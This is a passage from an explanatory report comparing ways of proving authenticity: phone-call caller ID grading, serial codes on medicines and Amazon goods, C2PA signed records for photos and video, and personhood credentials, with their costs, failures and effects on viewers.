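Some evidence of false grades is fairly direct. An invalid phone number cannot belong to the caller, so a call from one should never receive an A. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for phone companies, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers did so for 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B. The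 As were wrong, but the Bs may have been correct because a B does not mean the carrier vouches for the number.

Honest companies also make mistakes. A business may rent its numbers from one company and place calls through another, which has no direct way to verify the numbers. Or it may buy service from a reseller, so the originating company knows the reseller but not the business. In such cases, some companies have relied on the customer's promise, as Lingo did with Life Corporation before the fake Biden calls.

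The FCC calls the lack of specific criteria the primary cause of the false grades, but a paragraph later it names companies acting in bad faith as the main driver. Clearer criteria would help careless companies but do little about those that profit from robocalls. The FCC has proposed that an originating company may treat a number as verified if it assigned the number itself, or if the customer presents a certificate from the company that did. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not count. The agency also wants stricter rules for how phone companies vet their customers and the companies whose calls they carry.

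A company can also grade a call too low. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, gave the FCC evidence that companies may choose a low grade to reduce scrutiny. This could help explain why the companies that sign the most calls use A and C but hardly ever B, though TransNexus does not give a reason.

### Calls that arrive unsigned

In August, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025 before recovering.

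STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. If a signed call passes through an older network, it loses its authentication token. A company may choose such a route because it is cheap, but the trade association ACA International and others told the FCC that scammers' calls are deliberately sent this way to remove the token. TransNexus warned that a company could do this and still claim to comply, since it had signed the call at the start.

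Nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned, so a receiving company cannot treat a missing signature as proof of bad faith. Most unsigned calls are probably ordinary ones that crossed an old network. Email providers were in a similar position in 2020, when most clean mail failed DMARC.

In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over an internet-based network, except emergency and other public safety calls. Since the rules already require companies to sign such calls, the agency presumes that unsigned ones are unlawful. Calls from older networks would remain exempt, as would calls that gateway companies receive from abroad. Companies would also have to stop choosing an older network when they could use one that preserves the signature. The FCC asked whether robocallers' phone companies would respond by abandoning internet connections.

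Stricter treatment of low grades could harm people who have done nothing wrong. Convo provides a relay service in which sign-language interpreters place calls for deaf people. It told the FCC that its phone company planned to give these calls a C, which could cause other companies to block them or mark them as spam.

### Email and phone calls compared

| | Email | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the sender's identity | The sending domain, with its own records and keys | The phone company that the caller pays |
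| Who checks | The receiving email provider | The receiving phone company |
| Who judges how far to trust the sender | The receiving provider, partly from its users' complaints | The originating company sets a grade, which the receiving company combines with its own analysis |
| Who bears the cost of a false assurance | The domain loses reputation, and the provider's users get spam | Mostly the person who answers, unless the signing company loses its authorisation |
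| Coverage | About 89% of mail passes DMARC, by one measure | 54.8% of calls arrive signed |
| Can the receiver refuse unproven traffic? | Yes, and large providers do so for bulk mail | Not generally, though the FCC has proposed mandatory blocking for some calls |

The most important difference between email and phone verification is who decides whether to trust the sender. Email authentication proves only which domain sent a message. The receiving provider decides whether to trust that domain, and if it trusts too readily, its own users complain or leave. In the phone system, the caller's own provider makes the first judgement. The people it misleads are usually another company's customers, so it seldom hears from them.

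Phone companies could use signatures more like email providers use domains. Each signature identifies the company behind it, so a receiving company could build a reputation for each signer and give less weight to an A-level signature if the signer's previous A-level calls were often robocalls. TransNexus can already rank signers roughly this way. A signer with a bad reputation might return under a new name. The FCC hopes to make that harder, but receiving companies would still need to be as wary of new signers as email providers are of new domains.

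Refusing traffic is also riskier for a phone company than for an email provider, because a blocked call could be from a hospital, while a lost newsletter does little harm. Federal rules set out when phone companies may or must block calls, and require them to make all reasonable efforts not to block government emergency numbers.

### When authentication helped

Email authentication became much more useful once most honest senders adopted it, because providers could then treat messages that failed strictly without losing most legitimate mail. According to recent Cloudflare data, at most about 11% of all mail now fails authentication, and some of that is spam. Most genuine photographs still lack comparable proof, which is a serious obstacle for C2PA.

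SPF was already in use in 2005, but many honest companies set up full authentication only when they risked losing access to Gmail and Yahoo users. A few email providers serve so many people that they could set terms for all bulk senders. No phone company has comparable influence over the 10,872 voice providers in the FCC's robocall database, which is partly why the FCC is proposing to impose similar requirements itself.

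Complaints about deceptive caller ID fell between 2021 and 2024. Call authentication may help explain the fall because it made false numbers riskier to use, whereas fines could not explain it. But phone companies also block suspicious calls, and complaints alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

Authentication is most useful when the deception depends on a false name or number. Correctly graded, the fake Biden calls would have received a B at most. More than 96% of B-level calls in the August 2026 data were not robocalls, so other companies would have had little reason to block the fake calls based on a B alone. Kramer could also have rented a local number, and calls with the same cloned voice could then have correctly received an A.

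## Verifying genuine goods with serial codes

No law requires counterfeiters to label their goods as fake. Instead, governments and brands put marks on genuine goods that a wholesaler, pharmacist or buyer can check. This resembles email authentication, except that a medicine company has to print its mark on every box, where a counterfeiter can copy it, while a bank can keep its signing key secret.

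### Holograms and other visible marks

Holograms are difficult to make, but every genuine pack of a product usually carries the same one, so a counterfeiter needs to develop only one imitation. It only has to convince buyers who have no original to compare it with. If the imitation costs $20,000 to develop and the counterfeiter sells 100,000 fakes, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each.

Ordinary packaging has the same weakness. In October 2023, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2023), confirmed that two British wholesalers had received pens falsely labelled as the diabetes medicine Ozempic. The pens came from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, and their German packaging appeared authentic. A German laboratory found a type of insulin in suspected batches instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active ingredient, according to EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*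 (2023).

A serial code gives each pack its own number, which the maker also stores in a database. Anyone with a printer can copy the code, so the protection comes from checking it against the database. The check can show that the maker never issued the number or that a pharmacy has already sold the pack with that number.

### One pack through the EU medicines system

Since 9 February 2019, EU rules have required most prescription medicines to carry a serial code and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the box. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out each step.

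The manufacturer prints a square barcode on the box. The barcode contains a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the batch number and the expiry date. Software generates the serial numbers randomly, so a counterfeiter has less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a valid one.

Before the pack goes on sale, the company that holds the medicine's licence uploads the code to a network of national databases connected by a central hub. A database must reject a code if it already holds one with the same product code and serial number. Only people whose identity and role the operators have verified can upload codes or use the databases. Manufacturers pay for the system.

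Wholesalers do not have to scan every pack. They must check packs that customers return, and packs they buy from another wholesaler, unless that wholesaler holds the medicine's licence or distributes for the company that does.

The pharmacist checks the seal and scans the code when handing the medicine to the patient. If the database holds a matching active code, the pharmacist deactivates it and supplies the pack. The database must answer at least 95% of queries within 0.3 seconds, so the check should not hold up the queue. Hospitals may scan a pack at any time while they have it.

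If the code is unknown or inactive, an alert appears on the pharmacist's screen and the system records a possible falsification. A pharmacist who has reason to believe the pack may be fake must not supply it and must inform the authorities.

### What happens to a copied code

Suppose a counterfeiter copies the code from one genuine pack onto 1,000 fakes. If a pharmacy has already sold the genuine pack and deactivated its code, all 1,000 fakes will fail. If the genuine pack is still unsold, the first fake to reach a pharmacy will pass, and the other 999 will fail. The genuine pack will fail too, because its code is now inactive.

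To get 1,000 fakes past pharmacists, a counterfeiter would need 1,000 different active codes, each copied from a different unsold pack. Holograms, by contrast, become cheaper to copy per item as the number of fakes grows.

The protection is weaker earlier in the supply chain. A wholesaler's routine check does not deactivate the code, so many packs carrying copies of the same active code could pass. They would fail only when pharmacists tried to dispense them.

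The fake Ozempic pens carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers copied from genuine packs, according to the EMA, the EU's medicines agency. The codes exposed the fakes only when someone scanned them and the system showed that the serial numbers were inactive. The agency found no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any to patients. But the pens had already passed between wholesalers in different countries, and the German and Austrian regulators found that wholesalers in their countries had not followed required procedures.

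### False alerts and real detections

Most alerts have causes other than counterfeiting, such as a company uploading the wrong data, a scanner misreading the barcode, or a pharmacist deactivating the same pack twice. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), which runs the central hub, warned in the system's early phase that withholding every flagged pack could leave up to 2,000 products in short supply if 3% of scans produced a false alert. EMVO recommended dispensing flagged packs until the false-alert rate fell at least a hundredfold.

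The rate had since fallen to 0.08% by December 2025, less than half its January 2023 level, according to Queirós in *EMVO and EMVS Update*. Finland's rate was lower still, at about one alert for every 10,000 checks in 2025, according to Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish system. With around 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, that is about 45 alerts a day nationwide, compared with 13,500 at a rate of 3%.

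Frequent false alerts also weaken the system by discouraging people from using it. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) reports that some pharmacists admitted they did not deactivate packs because scanning produced so many alerts. In September 2023, pharmacies and hospitals were dispensing 26% of packs without deactivating them, even though all but six of the more than 116,000 pharmacies covered had connected to the system by the following March. By December 2025, that share had fallen to about 10%. When a pack is not deactivated, its code stays active, and a counterfeiter could copy it from the discarded box.

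Confirmed detections are rare. The European Commission counted 11 confirmed cases of falsification among medicines authorised at EU level between 2019 and its July 2024 report. The databases handle about 14 billion transactions a year. If the 0.08% alert rate applies to all of them, the system produces about 11 million alerts a year. Even though one case can involve many packs, almost all of these alerts must be false.

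The codes may have kept the count to eleven cases by deterring counterfeiters, or few fakes may have entered legal pharmacies in the first place. All the national authorities that answered the Commission's survey thought their supply chain had been safe before the rules. Nobody had monitored cases consistently before then, so there is no reliable baseline. The Commission believes the system makes it harder to bring fakes into the legal chain, but concluded that it could not yet firmly assess the effect.

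### The American system

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires a product identifier with a serial number on medicine packs. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must exchange electronic records as the medicines change hands, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains.

The main difference is that American pharmacists check serial numbers when they investigate a suspect product, not every time they dispense one. According to the drug distributor McKesson's *DSCSA Additional Dispenser Requirements* (2020), they must then verify at least three packages or 10% of the suspect product, whichever is greater. For 200 suspect packages, that means 20 checks. The check shows whether the manufacturer put that number on the product, so a number copied from a genuine pack may pass more than once.

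The electronic requirements took effect in November 2023, but regulators gave companies more time to comply. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* excuses small pharmacies from some of these requirements until 27 November 2027. A pharmacy counts as small if its owner employs at most 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

Fake Ozempic has entered the legitimate American supply chain several times. In one case, the authorities seized thousands of units. The warning reported in NewsNation's *FDA warns of fake Ozempic in US drug supply chain* listed a single serial number, which suggests that many packs shared it. *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic* (2025) describes several hundred units with a real lot number but false serial numbers, so a pharmacist who checked only the lot number would have found nothing wrong. In December 2025,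 the FDA (2025) announced that it had seized dozens more, again with a real lot number.

Scanning every pack at the pharmacy would probably have exposed the false serial numbers. But these cases include only what the authorities found, so they do not show that Europe has fewer fakes.

### Amazon's Transparency codes

Amazon sells a similar service to brands. Its *Transparency* describes a code on every unit of an enrolled product. Amazon either issues the codes or accepts the brand's existing serial numbers. It scans the codes when sellers' goods arrive at its warehouses. Sellers who ship orders themselves must enter the codes when they confirm an order, so Amazon can check the codes but does not see the items.

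The brand pays between 1 and 5 cents per code, depending on volume. Codes for 100,000 units cost $5,000, which matters little for expensive shoes but more for items that sell for a dollar.

Enrolment is voluntary, but once a product is fully protected, every seller needs valid codes to list it in the Amazon stores that support the program. The rule works because Amazon controls the listing and, often, the warehouse. The rule can also exclude genuine goods, because products that a brand made for another country's store fail the check. An honest reseller who imported them could lose the sale.

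According to Amazon's figures from May 2026, the program had enrolled more than 90,000 brands and verified over 2.7 billion units as genuine. These figures measure use of the codes and don't tell us how many fakes the codes stopped. Amazon also reports seizing more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2025, but that total covers all its measures, including investigations and police raids. In its report on 2024, Amazon said that brands' valid infringement complaints had fallen by around 35% since 2020. It credited its controls generally, so how much the codes contributed is unclear.

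### Estimates of the trade in fakes

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) use customs seizures to estimate the trade in counterfeit and pirated goods. The table combines their estimates from *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025* with earlier ones from *Global Trade in Fakes*.

| Year | Estimated trade in fakes | Share of world trade |
|---|---|---|
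| 2013 | $461 billion | 2.5% |
| 2016 | $509 billion | 3.3% |
| 2019 | $464 billion | 2.5% |
| 2021 | $467 billion | 2.3% |

Fakes made up an estimated 4.7% of EU imports in 2021, worth $117 billion. The fall in their share of world trade since 2019 does not show that countermeasures worked, because trade after the pandemic grew mainly in raw materials, and counterfeiters almost exclusively copy manufactured goods.

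These totals also cannot show whether serial codes work, because the codes protect only some products. Clothing, shoes and leather goods made up 62% of seized counterfeits, according to the OECD's *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025).

About 65% of seizures involved small parcels and mail. Shipments of fewer than ten items made up 79% of seizures in 2020–21, up from 61% in 2017–19. The OECD explains that many small parcels travel by ordinary cargo routes and never reach a facility equipped for thorough inspection. A fake sent straight from a foreign seller to a buyer's home also bypasses the pharmacists and warehouse workers who might have scanned it.

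### When a serial code helps

Serial codes work best in a closed supply chain, where every seller needs a licence or permission and a product without a valid code stands out. Someone must also be required to scan each item before the buyer receives it, and one authority must control which codes count as genuine, as Amazon does for its store and the linked databases do for EU medicines.

| | EU medicines | US medicines | Amazon Transparency | Sale between private individuals |
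|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sell | Licensed businesses | Licensed businesses | Sellers with valid codes | Anyone |
| Who checks the code | Pharmacist or hospital | Pharmacy | Amazon | The buyer, if anyone |
| What they check | Every pack | A sample of suspect packs | Every unit of a protected product | Whatever the buyer chooses |

Private sales usually lack all three conditions. Suppose someone sells a used designer handbag with a serial code. If the shop deactivated the code at the first sale, the genuine bag now gives the same result as a fake. If the code stayed active, any fake carrying a copy of it would pass. Amazon lets customers scan the codes it issues wherever they bought the product, but buyers have to bother to scan, and a valid result does not rule out a copied code. Marketplaces can reduce the risk in other ways, such as checking sellers' identities, and card networks can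 stop processing payments for sellers of fakes.

Serial codes can keep fakes out of pharmacies, but they don't protect patients who get medicines outside the closed chain. The European Commission reported that investigators had found most falsified medicines in illegal channels, often unauthorised websites. In 2025, Ireland's medicines regulator detained almost 14,000 packages of illegal or falsified medicines that members of the public had ordered, nearly three times as many as in 2024. A significant proportion were supposed weight-loss and diabetes drugs, according to HPRA (2026).

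Photographs and videos circulate online like goods in private sales, because anyone can post them and nobody has to check where they came from. A platform could do the checking that a pharmacist does for medicines, since it handles every upload. But a single-use code would not work, because people legitimately copy and share the same genuine photograph many times.

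## Verifying genuine photos, video and audio with signed records

A signed provenance record, unlike a single-use code, still works after people have copied it many times along with the picture. C2PA, the industry standard for these records, lets honest photographers provide proof that forgers should not be able to supply, much as DMARC does for banks sending email.

### One news photograph through C2PA

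Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a collapsed bridge. The camera holds a secret key for signing files and a certificate that identifies the camera as an approved product. A certification authority on a published trust list issues the certificate, but only after the product passes the conformance and security evaluation that C2PA requires. The certificate also states an assurance level, which depends on how securely the manufacturer built the product, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains.

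When the photographer takes a picture, the camera gathers statements about it, called assertions, such as the time and the camera model. It also computes a hash, a short code calculated from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another image with the same hash. The camera puts the assertions and the hash into a claim, signs it with the secret key and stores the result in the file.

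At the office, an editor crops the picture and brightens it. If the editing program supports C2PA, it first checks the camera's record and notes the result. It then adds a new entry with a list of both edits, a hash of the edited picture and the program's own signature. Each further edit in compatible software adds another entry. The newspaper can attach its name through an extension to the standard, but the core standard does not require the photographer's identity.

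A reader's software then verifies the most recent signature, traces its certificate back to the trust list and recalculates the hash. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* says approved checking tools must consult this list. A forger who creates their own certificate can produce a mathematically correct signature, but the certificate does not trace back to an approved authority.

The reader can fully check only the final version. As C2PA explains, the published file usually doesn't contain the original pixels, so nobody can recalculate the camera's hash from it. The reader has to trust the editing program's note that the camera's record was valid when the editor opened the picture. If the editor cropped the picture in a program without C2PA, the camera's hash would no longer match. The newspaper could still sign the cropped version, but then the newspaper itself would be vouching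 for the crop.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record shows that somebody with an approved key signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since. It also shows what the signer stated about the file's history. The truth of those statements depends on the signer, and even a file with an accurate history can give a misleading account of events.

| What happened to the bridge photograph | Result of the check |
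|---|---|
| The newspaper published it and nobody changed it | Valid |
| Somebody later painted out a rescue worker | Invalid, because the hash does not match |
| A social network removed the record | No record, as with a picture that never had one |
| Somebody reposted it a year later as a new disaster | Valid, with the original date for readers who look |
| The photographer had staged the scene | Valid |
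| The camera had photographed an AI image on a screen | Valid, unless the camera can recognise a screen |

Some manufacturers try to detect when a camera is photographing a screen instead of a real scene. Sony advertises that its *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, but no camera can check whether somebody staged a real scene.

### Cameras, phones, newsrooms and platforms

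*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists C2PA cameras from Leica, Canon and Nikon, as well as Google's Pixel 10 phone. Sony already offered verification to news organisations when it launched Camera Verify for photographers on 2 December 2026 (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). Camera Verify lets photographers share the results of a check as a web page, and it covers still images but not video.

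In September 2026, Apple announced its own design, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro, whose main camera sensor signs the pixels it captures (Apple, 2026). *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how it works. Each sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. When the user turns on Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can change it. The user can later send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. Viewers can then compare an edited photo with a version that shows what the sensor captured.

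Gregory works for the human rights organisation WITNESS, which has argued for such cameras for more than a decade. He considers Apple's approach the most reliable yet for showing that a photo came from a real sensor. But the user must choose the mode before taking the picture, which bystanders at a sudden event may not think to do.

Broadcasters see signing as an addition to their existing checks. EBU (2025) recommended both giving journalists better verification tools and guaranteeing the authenticity of content from trusted sources. Among social networks, LinkedIn displays the C2PA records it finds, and YouTube labels some videos "captured with a camera".

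California will require more from both platforms and manufacturers. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, keep that data where technically feasible, and tell users when it reliably shows that a file came from an AI system or a recording device.

The duty on manufacturers applies only to devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, the hidden disclosure must give the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the law covers phones and voice recorders as well as cameras. Manufacturers need comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications. The rules may still change. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* described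 a pending bill, SB 1000, which includes the finding that "AI provenance technology is still developing".

Young and colleagues worry that the California rules could lead platforms to show unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records. Readers might then trust a date that a forger typed in.

### How Nikon withdrew its certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Nikon said photographers could request a certificate through its online service and load it onto the camera. Eight days later, the company confirmed a fault found by the photographer Adam Horshack, which let the camera sign an image it had not captured. Nikon suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

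The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Later in September, Nikon told customers it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Honest photographers could no longer use their signed pictures as proof of provenance, because the signature alone did not distinguish those pictures from forgeries.

Revoking a certificate works only if verification tools check for revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available tools did not do this by default. When Horshack forced a tool to check, it correctly rejected his pictures. Nikon's manual warns that a camera will also display a revoked certificate as valid if it has not connected to the online service since the revocation.

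The problem persisted into 2026. For *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues ran a picture signed by the faulty camera through two approved checking tools. One reported the signature as valid and the other as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because the permitted method queries an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what somebody is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer tools to download a list of all revoked certificates and search it themselves, but the standard forbids this.

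The researchers found other weaknesses in the C2PA standard. Someone can replace the trusted timestamp on a record without detection. Manufacturers can leave some data outside the protected part of the file, as Google did with the location on the Pixel 10 Pro. The researchers changed the location of one photo, and an approved tool displayed the false location. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

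Young and colleagues are more optimistic about C2PA, which Microsoft helped to found. But they too conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results, because its owner controls the device and may be able to make it sign something false. They recommend building secure hardware into cameras. Records created in a well-run data centre are safer because anyone who wants to deceive does not control the computer. C2PA is therefore most secure for output from online AI services and least secure on many of the cameras that record real events.

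Phones protect their signing keys better than most cameras do, but not perfectly. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) forged signed records on Android, including one that labeled an AI-generated image as an unedited Pixel photo, even though Google's camera app had C2PA's highest security rating.

A faulty key does not have to discredit every camera of the same model. Apple also checks whether the raw data looks as though it came from one of its sensors. If a sensor's pictures differ too much from what that sensor should produce, Apple can revoke its images without affecting other customers' photos.

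### How many genuine files must carry a record

A valid signed record is useful even if few people have one, provided forgers cannot get one. As with email, the recipient can infer little from a missing record until almost all genuine files have one.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 items, 30 of them deceptive, and no deceptive item has a valid record. The table shows what a viewer can conclude about unsigned items as more of the 970 genuine ones are signed.

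| Genuine items with a signature | Unsigned genuine items | Unsigned deceptive items | Share of unsigned items that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 873 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 95% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 75% |

When 10% of genuine items are signed, an unsigned item is barely more likely to be deceptive than the average item, for which the chance is 3.0%. When 50% are signed, an unsigned item still has a 94% chance of being genuine. Even at 95%, a platform that removed everything unsigned would delete more genuine items than deceptive ones. Most unsigned items are deceptive only once more than about 97% of genuine items are signed.

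Coverage here means the share of genuine files that still have a valid record when they reach the viewer. If 95% of cameras signed their pictures, 90% of the records survived editing, and platforms preserved half of those that remained, only 43% of genuine items would reach the viewer with a valid record. About 5% of the items without one would then be deceptive. Platforms that strip records undo much of the benefit of signing pictures in the camera.

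Replacing old devices also takes time. Suppose every new device sold from 2028 signs by default, and each year a quarter of the people who still have an older device replace it. It would take more than ten years for 95% of people to have a signing device. Users can also turn the signature off. The California law does not apply to devices sold elsewhere, although manufacturers may prefer to make one version for everyone.

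Forged signatures do the most damage while coverage is low, as it was when the Nikon fault occurred. If forgers obtain valid signatures for three of the 30 deceptive items, and 97 genuine items are signed, then 3% of signed items are deceptive. That is the same share as in the whole feed, so viewers learn nothing from a signature. With 95% coverage, the same three forgeries would be 0.3% of signed items.

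### Witnesses without a signing device

If people come to expect a record, they may disbelieve those who cannot provide one. A villager who films soldiers burning houses may have a phone too old to sign the video, and a news agency across the border may receive only a copy forwarded through a messaging app, which may have removed any record. At 95% coverage, the villager's video would be one of the 49 unsigned genuine items, and a viewer who knew nothing else about it would be right to be suspicious.

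The coalition behind C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system in which people generally trust unsigned content less, but its answer to whether people should distrust content without credentials is "Maybe". The World Privacy Forum points out that missing C2PA data can lower trust. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unsigned content as signed content becomes common, and say that footage of human rights abuses, for example, may need other evidence.

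Some of these witnesses can use software instead of waiting for manufacturers. About fifteen years ago, WITNESS and its partner, the Guardian Project, began building what became ProofMode, a tool for capturing media that others can trust. Investigators can also compare a video with satellite images, weather records and other witnesses' footage. Such comparisons take hours of skilled work. A newsroom may do that work for an important video, but a person scrolling through a feed will not.

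The objection is strongest against rules that automatically penalise unsigned content. It is weak against offering signatures to people who want them, at least while so little content is signed that a missing record means almost nothing.

### Anonymous witnesses

A record that helps prove where a video came from could also help a government find the person who filmed it. The time, place and device may be enough to identify someone even without a name. C2PA allows people to remove some sensitive data and recommends that creators choose whether to use the system, but the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that companies that build C2PA into their products could override these protections. C2PA's own analysis of possible harms mentions loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

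A signing system can verify the device without identifying its owner. Apple puts the same signature on every finished Reference Image, so the signature does not show which phone took the picture. The phone also does not need to record its location. Gregory considers this separation of trust from identity one of the system's main strengths. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's servers. A witness who uses the system therefore has to trust Apple to protect their identity.

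California's rule requires the name and version of the device but not the owner's name. That is much less intrusive, although the recorded time and date could still help somebody who already has a list of suspects.

Privacy protections can also make records easier to falsify. Google left the Pixel's location data unprotected, which is how C2PA lets people remove such data later. This also let Golaszewski and colleagues insert a false location. They suggest additional signatures that would let a user remove the location but prevent anyone from replacing it unnoticed.

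### Dishonest signers

The trust list shows that a product met certain requirements, but not whether the person using it is honest. Golaszewski and colleagues add that approval relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't include examining the source code.

A camera company sells each camera only once, so it has less to gain from a false signature than a phone company that depends on robocallers. A scandal could also damage the camera company's whole brand. Nikon withdrew its certificates within weeks. The greater risk is a user who defeats the camera's security, because the manufacturer may not find out for months.

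For edited pictures, the publisher's name is often more informative than the camera's. A reader who trusts a newspaper can reasonably trust a cropped photo it signed. A propaganda site can also sign its pictures correctly, and the record will show that site as their source. As with email domains, somebody still has to judge the signer's reputation.

### How viewers read credentials

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed social media posts with provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made participants doubt deceptive images, especially when it revealed that an image combined several pictures. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest images. Many confused the credibility of the record with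 that of the picture.

Signed records often break for innocent reasons, such as when someone edits a file in an incompatible program. A warning about an invalid record could make a genuine photo look less trustworthy than a fake with no record. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. This would avoid many false alarms, but viewers would more often see no result.

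*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also describes the opposite risk, that people will treat a valid record as proof that the content is true. A staged photo with a "captured with a camera" notice could then be more persuasive than the same photo without one.

More detailed disclosures do not necessarily lead viewers to trust what a picture shows. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) let creators describe how they had used AI in posts about a US-Iran conflict, and viewers could see these descriptions alongside the creators' past disclosures. The 15 viewers used the information, but even when they approved of a disclosure, they did not consistently trust the picture's content. This may be sensible, since an honest account of how someone made a picture does not make its subject true. The study is too small to show how often people would open such details in an ordinary feed.

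### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, someone who did something wrong can dismiss genuine footage of it as AI-generated. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend."

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw different possible responses from the politician. Falsely calling a written report misinformation won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising, but the same claim was largely ineffective against video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so they may understate how well the claim works now.

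Suppose a genuine video shows a mayor taking money from a developer, and the mayor calls it a deepfake. If the video has a valid signed record from a secure camera, the mayor has to claim that somebody defeated the camera's security or staged the scene. That claim is harder to defend than just calling the video a deepfake, although few people could check it and known failures like Nikon's make it easier to believe.

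If the video has no record, the mayor may cite that as evidence of forgery. Today, a journalist can answer that most genuine videos have no record either. That answer becomes weaker as more videos are signed, so wider use of C2PA would help people whose footage is signed but make it easier to dismiss everyone else's.

Signed records can also help a liar discredit a genuine photo. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who opens a genuine photo in an AI program and makes a trivial edit. The program then adds an accurate record that someone used AI. If a platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers may conclude that the event in the photo never happened. Showing the original photo and the edited area would let them see that the edit was trivial.

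### Verifying the person instead of the file

Signed records do little to help in many conversations. Someone who hears a cloned voice on a phone call has no file to inspect, and people can post AI-written comments from any account. Some schemes therefore check whether a person is behind the account.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed one approach in *Personhood Credentials*. A person visits an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they are a real person who has not already received a credential. Their phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds the matching public key to a list of credential holders. When the person joins a website, the phone proves it has the secret key for an entry on the list without revealing which one. This method, called a zero-knowledge proof, prevents both the website and the issuer from learning who the visitor is.

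The phone also creates a different pseudonym for each website. A forum would see the same pseudonym every time the person returned, so it could ban them or limit them to one account. It could not match that pseudonym to the one the person uses on a dating site. An operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need credentials from 1,000 people.

Such a credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the person is honest or wrote the posts. The resident in the opening example who made a deepfake of the mayor would have qualified for one. People could sell or lend their credentials, thieves could steal them, and a holder could let an AI system use the account. People without identity documents might be unable to get one, and a government that controlled the only issuer could exclude its critics. Several issuers would reduce that last danger, but one person could then collect several credentials.

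Personhood credentials are better suited to limiting fake accounts than to checking whether a particular video is genuine. A bank cannot use them to confirm that a caller is a specific customer, because they are designed to hide the caller's identity.

### Where verification is practical now

Verification works best when the recipient knows who should have signed, can insist on proof and has an alternative for honest people who cannot supply it. Several organisations can meet these conditions without waiting for everyone else to adopt C2PA.

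| Setting | What the recipient can require | If the proof is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | Signed originals from its own photographers | Call the photographer and check other evidence |
| Insurer | Photos taken in the insurer's app | Send an inspector |
| Court | The original file and testimony about it | Let both sides present other evidence |
| Official announcement | Publication through a known official channel | Check with the agency |
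| Payment request | Approval through a separate, known channel | Do not pay |
| Open social feed | Nothing, in most cases | Usually no practical way to check |

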